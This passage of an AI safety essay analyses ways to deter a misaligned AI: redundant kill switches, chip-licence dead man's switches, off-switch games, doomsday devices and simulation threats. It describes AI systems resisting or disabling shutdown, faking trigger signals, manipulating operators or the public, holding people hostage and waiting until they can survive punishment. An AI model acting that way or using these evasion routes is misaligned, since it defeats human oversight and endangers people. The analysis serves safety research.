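Operators can recover some of that reliability by building more than one switch. Suppose they have five ways to shut an AI down and the AI has a 50 percent chance of disabling each. If its attempts succeed or fail independently, it has a 0.5^5, or about 3 percent, chance of disabling all five, so the chance that at least one survives is about 97 percent. Now suppose instead that a single discovery, such as an administrator's password, would let the AI disable all five, and that the AI has a 50 percent chance of making it. The chance that a switch survives is then 50 percent, the same as with only one switch.

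Most real systems probably lie somewhere in between. If the five routes have a one in ten chance of sharing such a weakness, the 97 percent falls to 92 percent, and adding more routes cannot raise it above 95 percent. After the first few routes, operators would do better to look for what the routes have in common than to add another.

In Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's plan, radio and the internet carry the shutdown signal to the device separately, but both routes then depend on the receiver and probably on the same type of key-safe. The plan limits the damage from a stolen key by issuing many equivalent keys, of which any one device knows only a few. If a device uses a key it should not have, that reveals the theft. The plan has no comparable protection for the decision to send the signal. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy think the AI's easiest move would probably be to manipulate public opinion until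 people gave up the switch voluntarily. That would disable every route that needs a person's order.

Redundancy also helps with the secrecy problem. Operators could announce and demonstrate one shutdown route while hiding how many others exist. That route would become less secret, but the AI would have evidence that the operators build shutdown routes that work. If it then disabled that route and two more that it found, it still could not tell whether any remained.

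### Bluffs and later promises

A dishonest operator might be tempted to withhold the details and save money by never building the switch, because the AI can't tell a bluff from a real switch with its details withheld, at least initially. In the earlier example, the AI gave the announcement a 70 percent chance of being true. If it comes to think that half of all such announcements are bluffs, the probability it assigns to a successful shutdown falls from 56 to 40 percent, and an honest operator's real switch no longer deters it either.

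How long a bluff can last depends partly on the size of the claimed shutdown system. Putting receivers in every device would involve factories, technical standards and many engineers, and an AI that examined a few circuit boards would notice if the receivers were missing. A claim that someone down the corridor can cut the power is much harder to disprove.

An AI also has general reasons to doubt what people tell it, as Lukas Finnveden explains in *Being honest with AIs*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Developers control much of what an AI remembers and sees, and they routinely test its behaviour in made-up situations, so a sensible AI might treat any surprising message as another test. This weakens true threats as well as false ones. For example, a video of a successful shutdown proves very little to an AI whose operators could have faked it.

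Finnveden accepts that developers may mislead an AI about the safety measures around it, because confusion makes those measures harder to subvert. He also suggests a more honest way to get most of the same benefit: telling the AI that some of what it has seen about safety measures is false, without saying which parts. This fits a hidden switch well, because the operators tell no lie that the AI could later hold against them, and the AI cannot safely plan around the safeguards it knows of. Finnveden adds that the most capable misaligned AIs could probably work out anyway that people were misleading them about safety measures.

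He wants developers to reserve strict honesty for offers, such as paying an AI to reveal that its goals differ from theirs. They could agree on a string of text, the "honesty string", and never lie to an AI when that string is present. They could also promise to compensate an AI that harmed its own interests by helping them, particularly if they had deceived it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules a company could adopt. The company would put its most trusted statements between special tags, block outsiders from using the tags, log each use, and publish a compliance report every quarter. It would also promise not to remove its own violations from the data it uses to train later models.

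The AI's best evidence would be the public record. Forethought thinks an advanced model might be able to distinguish years of real online argument about a policy from text a company had invented, though this is uncertain. The record so far is mixed. Finnveden criticises an experiment on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to conceal bad behaviour, because it resembled a genuine negotiation but the researchers had nothing to give the model when it confessed. In a later experiment, Ryan Greenblatt offered Anthropic's model Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment and kept the main commitments, although parts of the background story were false.

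Neither document is about making threats believable, and Finnveden thinks people should avoid threatening AIs altogether. But a company could state a true threat between honesty tags as easily as an offer. Bluffing would then become harder, because the company would have to either leave the bluff outside the tags, where the AI might wonder why such an important claim was not inside them, or put it inside and risk the credibility of every later tagged statement.

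Losing that trust would also make the AI harder to deter. Suppose operators promise continued operation in return for good behaviour, and the AI values this at 60 on the scale of the first section. If it thinks the promise has a 90 percent chance of being kept, and a broken promise is worth nothing to it, complying is worth 54. If it has caught them bluffing and thinks the chance is only 30 percent, complying is worth 18. If successful defiance is worth 100 and punishment 0, the AI must now think shutdown is more than 82 percent likely before it is deterred, up from 46 percent. So the operators would need a much more convincing threat just when the AI had stopped trusting them. Later models may also read about the lie. A bluff therefore makes most sense as a last resort against an AI that nobody expects to negotiate with again, and even then a real switch is much better.

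### An AI that gains by leaving the switch alone

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy mention the "off-switch game" as a forerunner of their idea, but the game contains no threat. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when an AI would leave its off switch alone because doing so served its own goal. In their model, a robot wants whatever a particular human wants, but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an act and can carry it out without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the act or switches the robot off. Switching off has a value of 0, whoever does it.

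Suppose the act is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If the robot acts at once, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If it waits, a well-informed human allows the act when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch in place, which is the average harm the veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad.

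The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. Suppose she is equally likely to choose wrongly whether the act is good or bad. The robot in the example gains by waiting as long as her error rate is below 40 percent. But if the robot is 95 percent sure that the act is good, it gains only if her error rate is below 5 percent. When the stakes are equal on both sides, her error rate must be lower than the probability that the act is bad. A robot that learns more about what people want will therefore defer to them less, unless their judgement improves too. Less deference is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the problem for any pattern of belief and human error, and found that the robot's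 choice depends on only five statistics.

Now suppose the AI has a fixed goal of its own, under which the act is worth 10 whatever people think of it. It gets 10 by acting at once and only 6 on average by waiting, because the human still vetoes the act 40 percent of the time, so it gains 4 by disabling the switch. The AI may be as unsure as before about what she wants, but it no longer needs her veto to catch its mistakes, because it isn't trying to give her what she wants. The off-switch game therefore offers a way to design a cooperative AI, but no protection against one that is already misaligned.

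A threat could restore the incentive. If the AI expects 0 when people catch it tampering, it will leave the switch alone as long as it thinks they have more than a 40 percent chance of catching it before it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave a penalty for disabling the switch to later work. In a toy simulation with no such penalty, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) studied an agent, the "child", that earns one reward of its own and another for care. A supervisor, the "mother", interrupts the child, which can switch her off to collect its own reward without interruption. In the training environment, the calculated tipping point came where the reward for care fell below about 0.82 of the child's own reward. With its own reward set high, the child frequently switched her off in all five runs of each "stop" condition, but hardly ever in the "correction" conditions.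 How people intervene may therefore matter as well as how often, though the simulation is too simple to settle this.

Recent work has also found that a fully helpful AI may bypass its switch. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side know something that the other does not. In their main example, a human wants to delete files from a computer that runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that suits one version, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. If the code runs, the payoffs are:

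| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Human has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Human has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

A human with version 1.0 refuses permission, because running unknown code is worth −1 to her on average. A human with version 2.0 agrees. If the AI always waits for her decision, the average payoff is 1. But when the AI holds the code for version 1.0, waiting averages −0.5, because the human with version 1.0 blocks a payoff of +3 and the human with version 2.0 allows a payoff of −1. Running the code at once averages +1. The AI therefore does best by running version 1.0 code without asking and waiting only when it holds the other kind, which raises the overall average to 7/4.

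The problem disappears if the AI can tell the human everything it knows. Short of that, Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information, giving the AI less, or letting them exchange a limited amount can each make the AI defer less often under the best joint plan.

Even a warning may fail if the human gives it no weight. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that can see that a shelf bracket is about to give way. Lifting the item is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30 percent, so the lift looks worth 49 to her on average, and she would let it go ahead even if the robot asked her to check. The robot foresees this. Because asking would reduce the payoff by 100, it doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. If both sides understood a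 request as a sign of danger, she would stop the lift, and they would gain 96 on average over a robot that never asks. Tong calls this loss the price of communication that is not credible. The robot and the operator want the same thing here. An operator who suspected the robot of pursuing some other goal would have even less reason to rely on its requests or its silence.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that the safety of an AI that defers to people depends on whether they recognise when to shut it down and are willing to do it. He instead explores a design in which the AI's main goal is to be shut down, and it helps people if it cannot achieve that. The AI would work inside a deliberately weak enclosure, with a stronger one around it and an off button between the two. Any dangerous ability should be enough for the AI to escape the weak enclosure and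 reach the button. For instance, the operators could set up a web page that shuts the AI down when the AI visits it, so an AI that gained open access to the internet would switch itself off.

Conitzer lists several ways this design could go wrong. The AI might seek a more certain shutdown by destroying the world, or create other AIs to make sure it stayed off. People might react to each shutdown by strengthening the inner enclosure and starting again, which would defeat the purpose. The kill switch also can't deter this AI, because shutdown is what it most wants. Conitzer suggests that the operators could instead offer shutdown as a reward for finished work, but the AI would have to believe that they would switch off a system that had just proved useful.

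## Dead man's switches and mutual destruction

Most of the switches described so far do nothing until somebody notices that an AI has misbehaved and decides to stop it. People may notice too late, as in the July breach, or may be reluctant to lose the AI's services. A dead man's switch avoids both problems because it acts automatically when a regular human signal stops, for example because an AI has killed the people who send it or locked them out of the controls.

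Everyday dead man's switches are fail-safe. A lawn mower stops when the user lets go of the handle, and stopping does no harm if the user's hand just slipped. A "fail-deadly" system retaliates by default, as some nuclear forces are meant to. Proposals for restraining AI include both kinds, along with an arrangement that needs no device because the AI could not keep running without people.

### Computers that stop unless people renew them

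The simplest proposal, known on AI safety forums as a "dead-switch", is a mechanical timer wired into the power supply of a computing cluster. The power goes off unless an operator resets the timer at set intervals. A more elaborate version would halt nearly all processing unless somebody reset it within a week, leaving just enough running to protect the model's weights. An AI that seized its data centre would have at most seven days to escape or to get somebody to reset the timer.

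Supporters of dead man's switches accept that a superintelligence would get around one, and intend them for the less capable systems that come earlier. A switch controls only the machines it is wired to, so developers would also have to stop the AI from copying itself elsewhere or persuading someone to copy it. Even if developers could guarantee this, the switch would still be useful, because an AI confined to one data centre can do harm from there and a timer limits how long the harm lasts. Critics disagree, arguing that developers who could guarantee this would no longer need the switch.

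Other writers would put the timer in the chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, described chips that carry a digital licence, which a regulator would renew periodically. A chip whose licence had expired would stop or slow down. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version that manufacturers might be able to install on existing chips through a firmware update (firmware is the built-in software that starts and runs a chip). It works as follows:

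1. A regulator creates a small file that names one chip, carries a licence number and grants a quantity of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a secret cryptographic key.
2. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the file names this chip, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. The chip records the number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
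4. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and refuses to compute until it receives another licence.

Petrie's sample licence grants 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days. He designed the scheme mainly to make smuggled chips useless, but it would also work as a dead man's switch, because every licensed chip would stop unless regulators renewed its licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would give a national regulator or a treaty body the power to renew licences, as part of a "pause button" for AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests metering arithmetic operations or memory transfers instead of clock cycles.

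An AI that runs on licensed chips would lose its computing power when the licences expired, but it would keep its weights and could start running again under a new licence. The loss would be permanent only if nobody were left to issue one, or if people refused to. The threat is therefore strongest against an AI that might kill everyone. It is weaker against one that might commit a smaller offence, because its owners would probably want to turn the chips back on afterwards.

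The threat could fail in several ways. Owners might save up licences, so Petrie would make them prove that they had used the old ones before they received more. Anyone who stole the regulator's key could forge licences indefinitely, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators. Attackers might also tamper with the meter or disable the part that halts the chip.

Even a genuine licence may last too long. The most secure place to record used licences is memory that a chip can write to only once, but Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. If each licence takes one bit and the chip is to last five years, 100 bits allow a new licence every 18 days, but 20 bits allow only one every three months. An AI that attacked just after a renewal could keep using its chips until the licence expired. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to request new permission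 from the regulator each time it starts up, which avoids the memory shortage but makes the system more complicated.

A less obvious threat to the switch is automation for convenience. Petrie expects owners to automate most of the reporting and licence entry, and for chips with advance approval, a server could sign requests immediately. This is sensible for export control, but if the server keeps signing after everybody is dead, the licence no longer depends on a human. A dead man's switch needs at least one step that a living person performs, such as carrying the licence to the data centre on a physical device, which owners will find inconvenient.

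The hardware is not ready for a determined opponent either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers firmware licences on current chips very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state, though security cameras and similar safeguards might help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the security problems of on-chip controls as severe and unsolved, and warns that correcting a flaw could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. An AI capable enough to need such a restraint might have about the same skills as a state's engineers, although it would still need a person or robot to handle the chips.

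Intruders might also seize a shutdown mechanism based on chip licences, and Sastry and colleagues add that a misaligned AI might do the same. They therefore favour remote enforcement, if at all, only in a narrow set of cases where the expected harm is very high.

### Destroying Earth if the lights go out

A far more drastic idea comes from an online discussion about whether nuclear deterrence might work on an AI. In this scenario, a few astronauts live on an asteroid, out of regular contact with Earth. If they see the planet's lights go out, they launch self-replicating machines that consume everything on Earth's surface, so the AI loses whatever it was trying to accomplish there.

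The idea's one strength is that the astronauts threaten the AI's goal itself, so they might deter even an AI that does not mind being switched off. An AI that killed everyone to cover Earth with solar panels, or to preserve some arrangement it had made there, would lose the panels or the arrangement.

The threat could lapse before the AI did anything, since the astronauts might run out of food, lose their nerve or come to doubt that retaliating would do any good. The AI could destroy the asteroid, intercept the machines, or establish itself somewhere they could not reach. It could also behave well until it could survive the punishment. Participants in such discussions have pointed out that an AI powerful enough to kill everyone on Earth could probably also deal with a small outpost.

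Automating the launch would get around the astronauts' doubts, but nobody would be there to notice if the lights had gone out for another reason, such as an asteroid impact or a fault in the telescope.

### Keeping AI dependent on people

A third proposal would keep the AI's survival dependent on human labour. Today people run the power stations, repair the data centres and make the chips, so an AI that killed everybody would eventually stop working too. Supporters would preserve this dependence by delaying the handover of critical infrastructure to AI, controlling where chips are made and used, and designing data centres that need people to operate them.

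The trigger here is the loss of the workers. No sensor has to detect it, nobody has to order retaliation, and a false alarm cannot set it off. The AI would lose electricity as fuel ran out and equipment failed, then lose its chips as they wore out with no replacements. To remove this threat, it would have to build machines that do the workers' jobs, which would probably take years, so it couldn't do this in a sudden first strike.

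People would probably help an AI stop depending on human workers. Companies already want robots that mine, build and maintain things, because robots may be cheaper than workers. An AI wouldn't need to plot to encourage this. Each step of automation would make it less dependent on people, and the last steps matter most. Before turning on people, an AI would need to replace only the jobs its own machines rely on, not every human job.

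The threat of mutual destruction may delay an AI's attack more than prevent it. Suppose an AI that acts now has a 20 percent chance of keeping its machines running without people, and that ten years of automation would raise this to 90 percent. If it cares only about eventual success, it does better to wait if it thinks its chance of still being able to act in ten years is above about 22 percent (20 divided by 90). An AI that expects developers to replace it next year may attack at once despite the poor odds, while one that expects to stay will cooperate for now. People could use those years to find out whether it is misaligned, if they don't take its cooperation as proof that it isn't.

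Dependence on workers also protects only those workers. If an AI needed 50 million people to keep the mines, factories and power stations going, that need would give it no reason to spare anyone else, and it would not have to treat the 50 million well.

### Meeting the trigger's literal condition

A dead man's switch responds to a signal that people take as evidence of something they care about. An AI can try to preserve the signal while removing what it stands for. In the astronaut example, the obvious way to do this is to leave the lights on.

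| Signal that holds the device back | What people take it to show | How an AI could keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| Lights visible from space | Civilisation has survived | Leave the lights on after everyone is dead |
| An operator's weekly reset | People still control the data centre | Threaten, bribe or deceive the operator, or operate the switch with a robot |
| A signed chip licence | A regulator has approved the computing | Steal the key, or send the regulator false reports |
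| Contact with a headquarters | Its leaders are alive and free | Answer in the leaders' voices |

Designers could choose signals that are harder to fake, such as an in-person meeting between people from different countries, with questions that change each time. This would help against an impostor on the telephone, but it would not detect an AI that had persuaded everyone at the meeting that all was well. No instrument measures whether people are in control of their future, and the people concerned may disagree about whether they are.

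An AI could also stay below the trigger by advancing gradually. MIRI's worry about salami slicing, described in the first section, is most serious when the punishment is this extreme. Suppose an AI manages a tenth of a country's electricity this year and a little more each year after, always at the request of the grid's owners. Destroying the planet would be an absurd response to any single step, even the one after which people could no longer take the grid back. Chip licences are better suited to gradual encroachment because regulators can cut an allowance by a tenth as easily as refuse it.

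People might refuse to retaliate even after an open takeover. If an AI governed the world but left eight billion people alive and reasonably fed, a doomsday device would kill the people it was supposed to protect. The astronauts would have good reason not to launch, and the AI could predict that. An automatic device would remove their choice, but people living under the AI's rule would then have a strong reason to help the AI dismantle the device.

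The device could still deter an AI from killing everyone. Suppose an AI values killing everyone at 100, ruling over living people at 95 and being punished at 0. By the inequality in the first section, a threat to retaliate only if it kills everyone should make it prefer to rule as long as it puts the chance of retaliation above 5 percent, so even a rather doubtful threat should be enough. People would have lost control but kept their lives, which is a much smaller success than deterring a takeover.

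### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, is the closest thing to a doomsday device that any government is known to have built. It came online in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which relays the recollections of Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces. It was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union could retaliate after a nuclear attack had killed its leaders. Command missiles would transmit the launch order to other missiles in their silos, bypassing the usual chain of command.

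The journalist Nicholas Thompson described how the system worked in an interview carried by KPBS (2009). An official had to turn it on during a crisis. It then checked for evidence of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found any, it tried to contact the defence authorities, and shut itself off if it reached them. If it could not reach them, it gave a junior officer in a bunker the power to launch.

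Sources disagree about how automatic the last step was. Blair (1993), one of the first Western writers to describe the system, wrote that it allowed thousands of warheads to be launched automatically if the top commanders were dead or out of action. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that several former officials also described an automatic trigger, which the leadership would activate only in a crisis. But General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had judged such systems too dangerous and unreliable, and had stopped developing them.

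In a 1993 interview summarised in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), the missile engineer Viktor Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, with sensors for seismic shock, light and radiation. He said that his superiors approved the design but Marshal Akhromeev rejected it. Podvig used Soviet documents in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) and concluded that the system never operated in a fully automatic mode. Podvig's account seems the most reliable because it does not rest on memory alone, although he notes that the Soviet record is fragmentary. If he is right, Soviet leaders were prepared to destroy their enemy after their own deaths but still wanted a person to make the final decision.

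The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter, which is odd if the system was meant to deter an attack. Thompson gave three reasons: the Soviets were habitually secretive, they feared the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and its purpose was to restrain their own leaders rather than to provide ordinary deterrence. If radar showed what could be either incoming missiles or a flock of geese, the leaders could turn Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was real and they died. Podvig found that officials in the 1980s discussed activating an automatic mode in a threatening period and notifying the adversary, but the idea had too little support among the leadership.

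Expiring chip licences might calm officials in a similar way. Someone with only weak evidence against an AI could decline to renew its licences, or put off the decision, without ordering a shutdown that might prove unnecessary. Officials would be more patient if they knew that, whatever happened to them, the chips would stop in a few days.

Perimeter is a less encouraging precedent for detection. It lay dormant until officials recognised a crisis, and they might not recognise an AI takeover. Keeping a similar device permanently active would solve that problem but give it many more years in which to malfunction. Once active, Perimeter checked for a nuclear explosion and a dead telephone line. These conditions suited a war between states, but an AI could take control without causing either.

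### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Mutually assured destruction is a standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. During the Cold War it depended on weapons that could survive a first strike, though few of them had to. Podvig cites a Soviet document suggesting that the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, but thought that those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

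Human defences against an AI would need the same kind of margin, but the AI may be much closer to them than American missiles were to Soviet launchers. The United States had no role in testing Perimeter, whereas an AI might help design the devices, write their software or run the networks that connect them.

The two sides in the Cold War also had comparable stakes. Burr and Savranskaya recount a 1972 exercise in which Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. A general who was present recalled that Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button, and asked whether it was definitely an exercise. A Soviet study in 1968 had already found that the country could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. American leaders also had cities and families to lose, so each side could judge fairly well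 what the other feared.

Nobody can know how a misaligned AI would view the destruction of Earth. The AI might consider it a total loss, a setback, or irrelevant to a goal it could pursue elsewhere. In the last two cases, carrying out a threat of mutual destruction would harm people far more than the AI, because people would lose everything they have. The AI may therefore doubt that they would go through with it.

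Even opponents who had studied each other for decades made serious mistakes. The interviews that Burr and Savranskaya published led the original study's analysts to conclude that American experts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far Soviet leaders were deterred. Virtually all the Soviet officials believed that the United States was preparing a first strike. These opponents were human beings who could meet, spy on each other and read each other's newspapers, whereas people may not know an AI's goals, how many copies of it exist, or whether several AIs are acting together.

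An AI could also use dead man's switches against people. It could arrange for something terrible to happen whenever it failed to send a regular signal, such as the release of a virus or the collapse of a power grid, and then warn people not to switch it off. It may not need to build anything if people already depend on it. A country that cannot run its hospitals without an AI cannot safely switch it off, so dependence that was supposed to protect people from the AI would make the AI harder to stop. An AI that captured a doomsday device could threaten to use it, which would be worse than if nobody had built one.

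### Several devices and the risk of accident

Defenders of mutual destruction reply that the devices need not be impossible to disarm, as long as disarming them is more trouble than getting rid of people is worth to the AI. With ten independent devices, it might decide it is simpler to finish its task without killing anybody. Suppose that getting rid of people is worth 10 more to the AI than working around them, and disarming each device reduces that advantage by 1.5. Disarming six devices would reduce it by 9, so the AI would attack, but a seventh would bring the reduction to 10.5, and it would leave people alone.

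This is the best argument for such devices, but it depends heavily on two figures. If an AI expects people to shut it down soon, it gains much more than 10 by removing them and might think it worthwhile to disarm 50 devices. Each device may also become easier to disarm as the AI learns from the first few, especially if they share components or suppliers. The argument fails altogether if the AI can keep all the devices from triggering at once by keeping people alive under its control.

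More devices also mean more accidents. Suppose a doomsday device has a 0.1 percent chance of going off by mistake each year. Over 50 years, the chance of an accident is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9 percent. If an AI would otherwise have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone in that period, the device has to prevent about half of those attacks to offset the risk it adds. Ten such devices, each able to destroy the planet on its own, would have about a 39 percent chance of an accident over the same 50 years.

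Designers could require two of the ten devices to agree before any of them acts. If their errors were independent, the chance that two would go wrong in the same year at some point over 50 years would fall to about 0.2 percent. The AI would have to disarm nine devices instead of ten, so the deterrent would be almost as strong.

Errors in separate warning systems often have a common cause. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, explains that the American and Russian systems use both satellites and radar to look for signs of an attack, which screens out mistakes that affect only one of them. This does not help with errors that arise outside both. In 1979 a training tape played by mistake on American warning computers and showed a large Soviet attack. In 1980 a faulty computer chip caused a similar false alarm. Barrett also lists a false Soviet alarm from reflected sunlight in 1983 and a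 Norwegian research rocket in 1995 that resembled a submarine-launched missile on Russian radar. He treats a false signal from Dead Hand as one of three main ways an accidental nuclear war could start.

None of these alarms led to a launch, but people and further checks stood between the alarms and the weapons. In the 1983 case, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and told his superiors so. Popular accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war, but Podvig describes a Soviet procedure with more safeguards than those accounts suggest, in which commanders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before retaliating. On either account, an automatic doomsday device would remove the people and delays that kept a false alarm from causing a disaster.

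The 0.1 percent figure is only an illustration, and good engineers might do much better. Podvig reports that Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. At one chance in a million a year, the risk over 50 years would be 0.005 percent. But nobody could confirm a rate that low by testing, because a thousand years without a failure would be far too few to distinguish it from one chance in ten thousand a year. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch by Perimeter was impossible to know, though clearly higher in a crisis.

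A false trigger in a timer or a chip licence would cause a repairable outage. Such a switch could misfire every few years and still be worth having, provided hospitals and other essential users had a backup. These accidents might weaken the switch more than they hurt the public, because operators who lost several days' work when somebody forgot to reset a timer would be tempted to have a program reset it.

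## Telling an AI that it may be in a simulation

Doomsday devices can't deter an AI that can disarm all of them. In a 2007 post to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, Rolf Nelson suggested a threat that gives the AI nothing to disarm, because people would carry it out only in a future where they had already won.

Nelson imagined two versions of 2040. In one, people build a friendly AI, one that wants what they want, and all is well. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to work out a calculation to 400 decimal places. It is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everybody as a side effect. Nelson asked what somebody in 2007 could do about the second future if nothing could make it less likely.

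### Nelson's promise

His answer was a public promise, which works as follows:

1. People announce that if they get a friendly AI, they will later ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed instead.
2. The friendly AI gives the copy the same goals, beliefs and observations that the rogue AI would have had in 2040, so the copy has no reliable way of knowing that it is a copy.
3. The friendly AI runs the copy up to the point where the copy believes it is about to decide whether to destroy mankind.
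4. If the copy goes ahead, the friendly AI ends the simulation and the calculation never gets finished. If the copy makes itself friendly and does the calculation harmlessly, the friendly AI lets it finish.

A real rogue AI that has read the internet will know about the promise. It can't be sure whether it is the real one in 2040 or the copy in 2050, so it may hold back even though nobody in its own world could punish it. Nelson hoped for a small chance of success.

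He added a second promise in case the first was badly designed. People would ask the friendly AI which promise, of those they could have made in 2007, would have been most effective on a rogue AI, and then act as though they had made that one. This leaves the friendly AI to work out the best promise, but the rogue AI also has to work out the terms for itself.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Nelson soon found a precedent in philosophy. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Adam Elga imagined a villain who is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, tells Dr. Evil that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and that the duplicate's experiences match his exactly. The force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is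 as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should therefore surrender.

The argument rests on a principle of indifference: if you know that several people in your world are in a state you can't distinguish from your own, you should give equal credence to being each of them. (Credence is degree of belief, from 0 to 1.) Elga defends it with a case in which researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and also toss a coin that has a 10 percent chance of landing heads. When Al wakes, there are four possibilities: he is Al or the duplicate, and the coin landed heads or tails. Elga makes three claims about what Al should then believe:

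- His credence in heads should be 10 percent, because waking up told him nothing about the coin.
- If he learned that he was Al, it should still be 10 percent, because the duplication happens either way. So "tails and Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and Al".
- If he learned only that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it should again be 10 percent. So "tails and duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads and Al".

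"Tails and Al" and "tails and duplicate" must therefore be equally likely, at 45 percent each. The two heads cases have the remaining 10 percent, 5 percent each, so Al is as likely to be the duplicate as the original.

The argument depends most on the third claim. To support it, Elga has the researchers let only Al wake if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Someone was bound to wake up with these memories, so whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin. Critics have replied that this step is circular because it is justified only for someone who already accepts indifference. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that such principles confuse risk, where the odds are known, with uncertainty, where they are not, and tend to produce incoherent views in paradoxical cases. An AI that agreed with Weatherson might decline to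 assign any probability to being a copy.

Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in a state like his own and each to be tortured if it *did* surrender. The defence force could answer with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga disliked the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on this "brain race". In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson guessed that Elga would not surrender in Dr. Evil's place, but admitted that nobody could test this. An AI might likewise accept the argument and not act on it.

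### How likely a simulation must seem

Nelson's rogue AI has less reason than Dr. Evil to give in. Elga limits his principle of equal credence to duplicates in the same world. He rejects as absurd the stronger claim that all indistinguishable situations deserve equal credence, because you would then have to give even odds to being a brain in a vat. In Nelson's plan, people make the copy only if they got a friendly AI instead of the rogue one, so the real AI and the copy belong to different possible futures. Elga's principle therefore doesn't cover them, and the AI has to estimate how likely people were to get a friendly AI.

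Suppose a rogue AI thinks people had a 20 percent chance of getting a friendly AI instead, and a 50 percent chance of then keeping their promise to simulate a copy of the rogue one. The future with a copy has a weight of 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, and the future with a real rogue AI has a weight of 0.8. The AI's credence that it is the copy should be 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11 percent.

A participant in a later forum discussion worked out whether that would be enough. Let *Pb* be the AI's chance of finishing its calculation if it seizes the Earth, *Pg* its chance if it spares people, and *Pn* its credence that it is not in a simulation. If it ignores the promise, it succeeds only when it is real, so its overall chance is *Pb* × *Pn*. If it heeds the promise, its chance is *Pg* in either case. Ignoring the promise therefore pays if

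*Pb* × *Pn* > *Pg*.

If *Pb* is 0.99 and *Pg* is 0.90, the AI does better by ignoring the promise when *Pn* is above 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. The promise therefore deters the AI only if its credence in being simulated exceeds about 9 percent, so a credence of 11 percent is just enough. This is the inequality from the first section with *W* = 0.99, *C* = 0.90 and *P* = 0.

| Chance of success if it seizes the Earth | Chance if it spares people | Credence in a simulation needed to deter it |
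|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.50 | about 49% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | about 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | about 1% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.1% |

The forum calculation assumes that the simulators would let a well-behaved copy finish. If the AI expects them to do that only half the time, the 9 percent in the second row rises to about 17 percent, so 11 percent is no longer enough.

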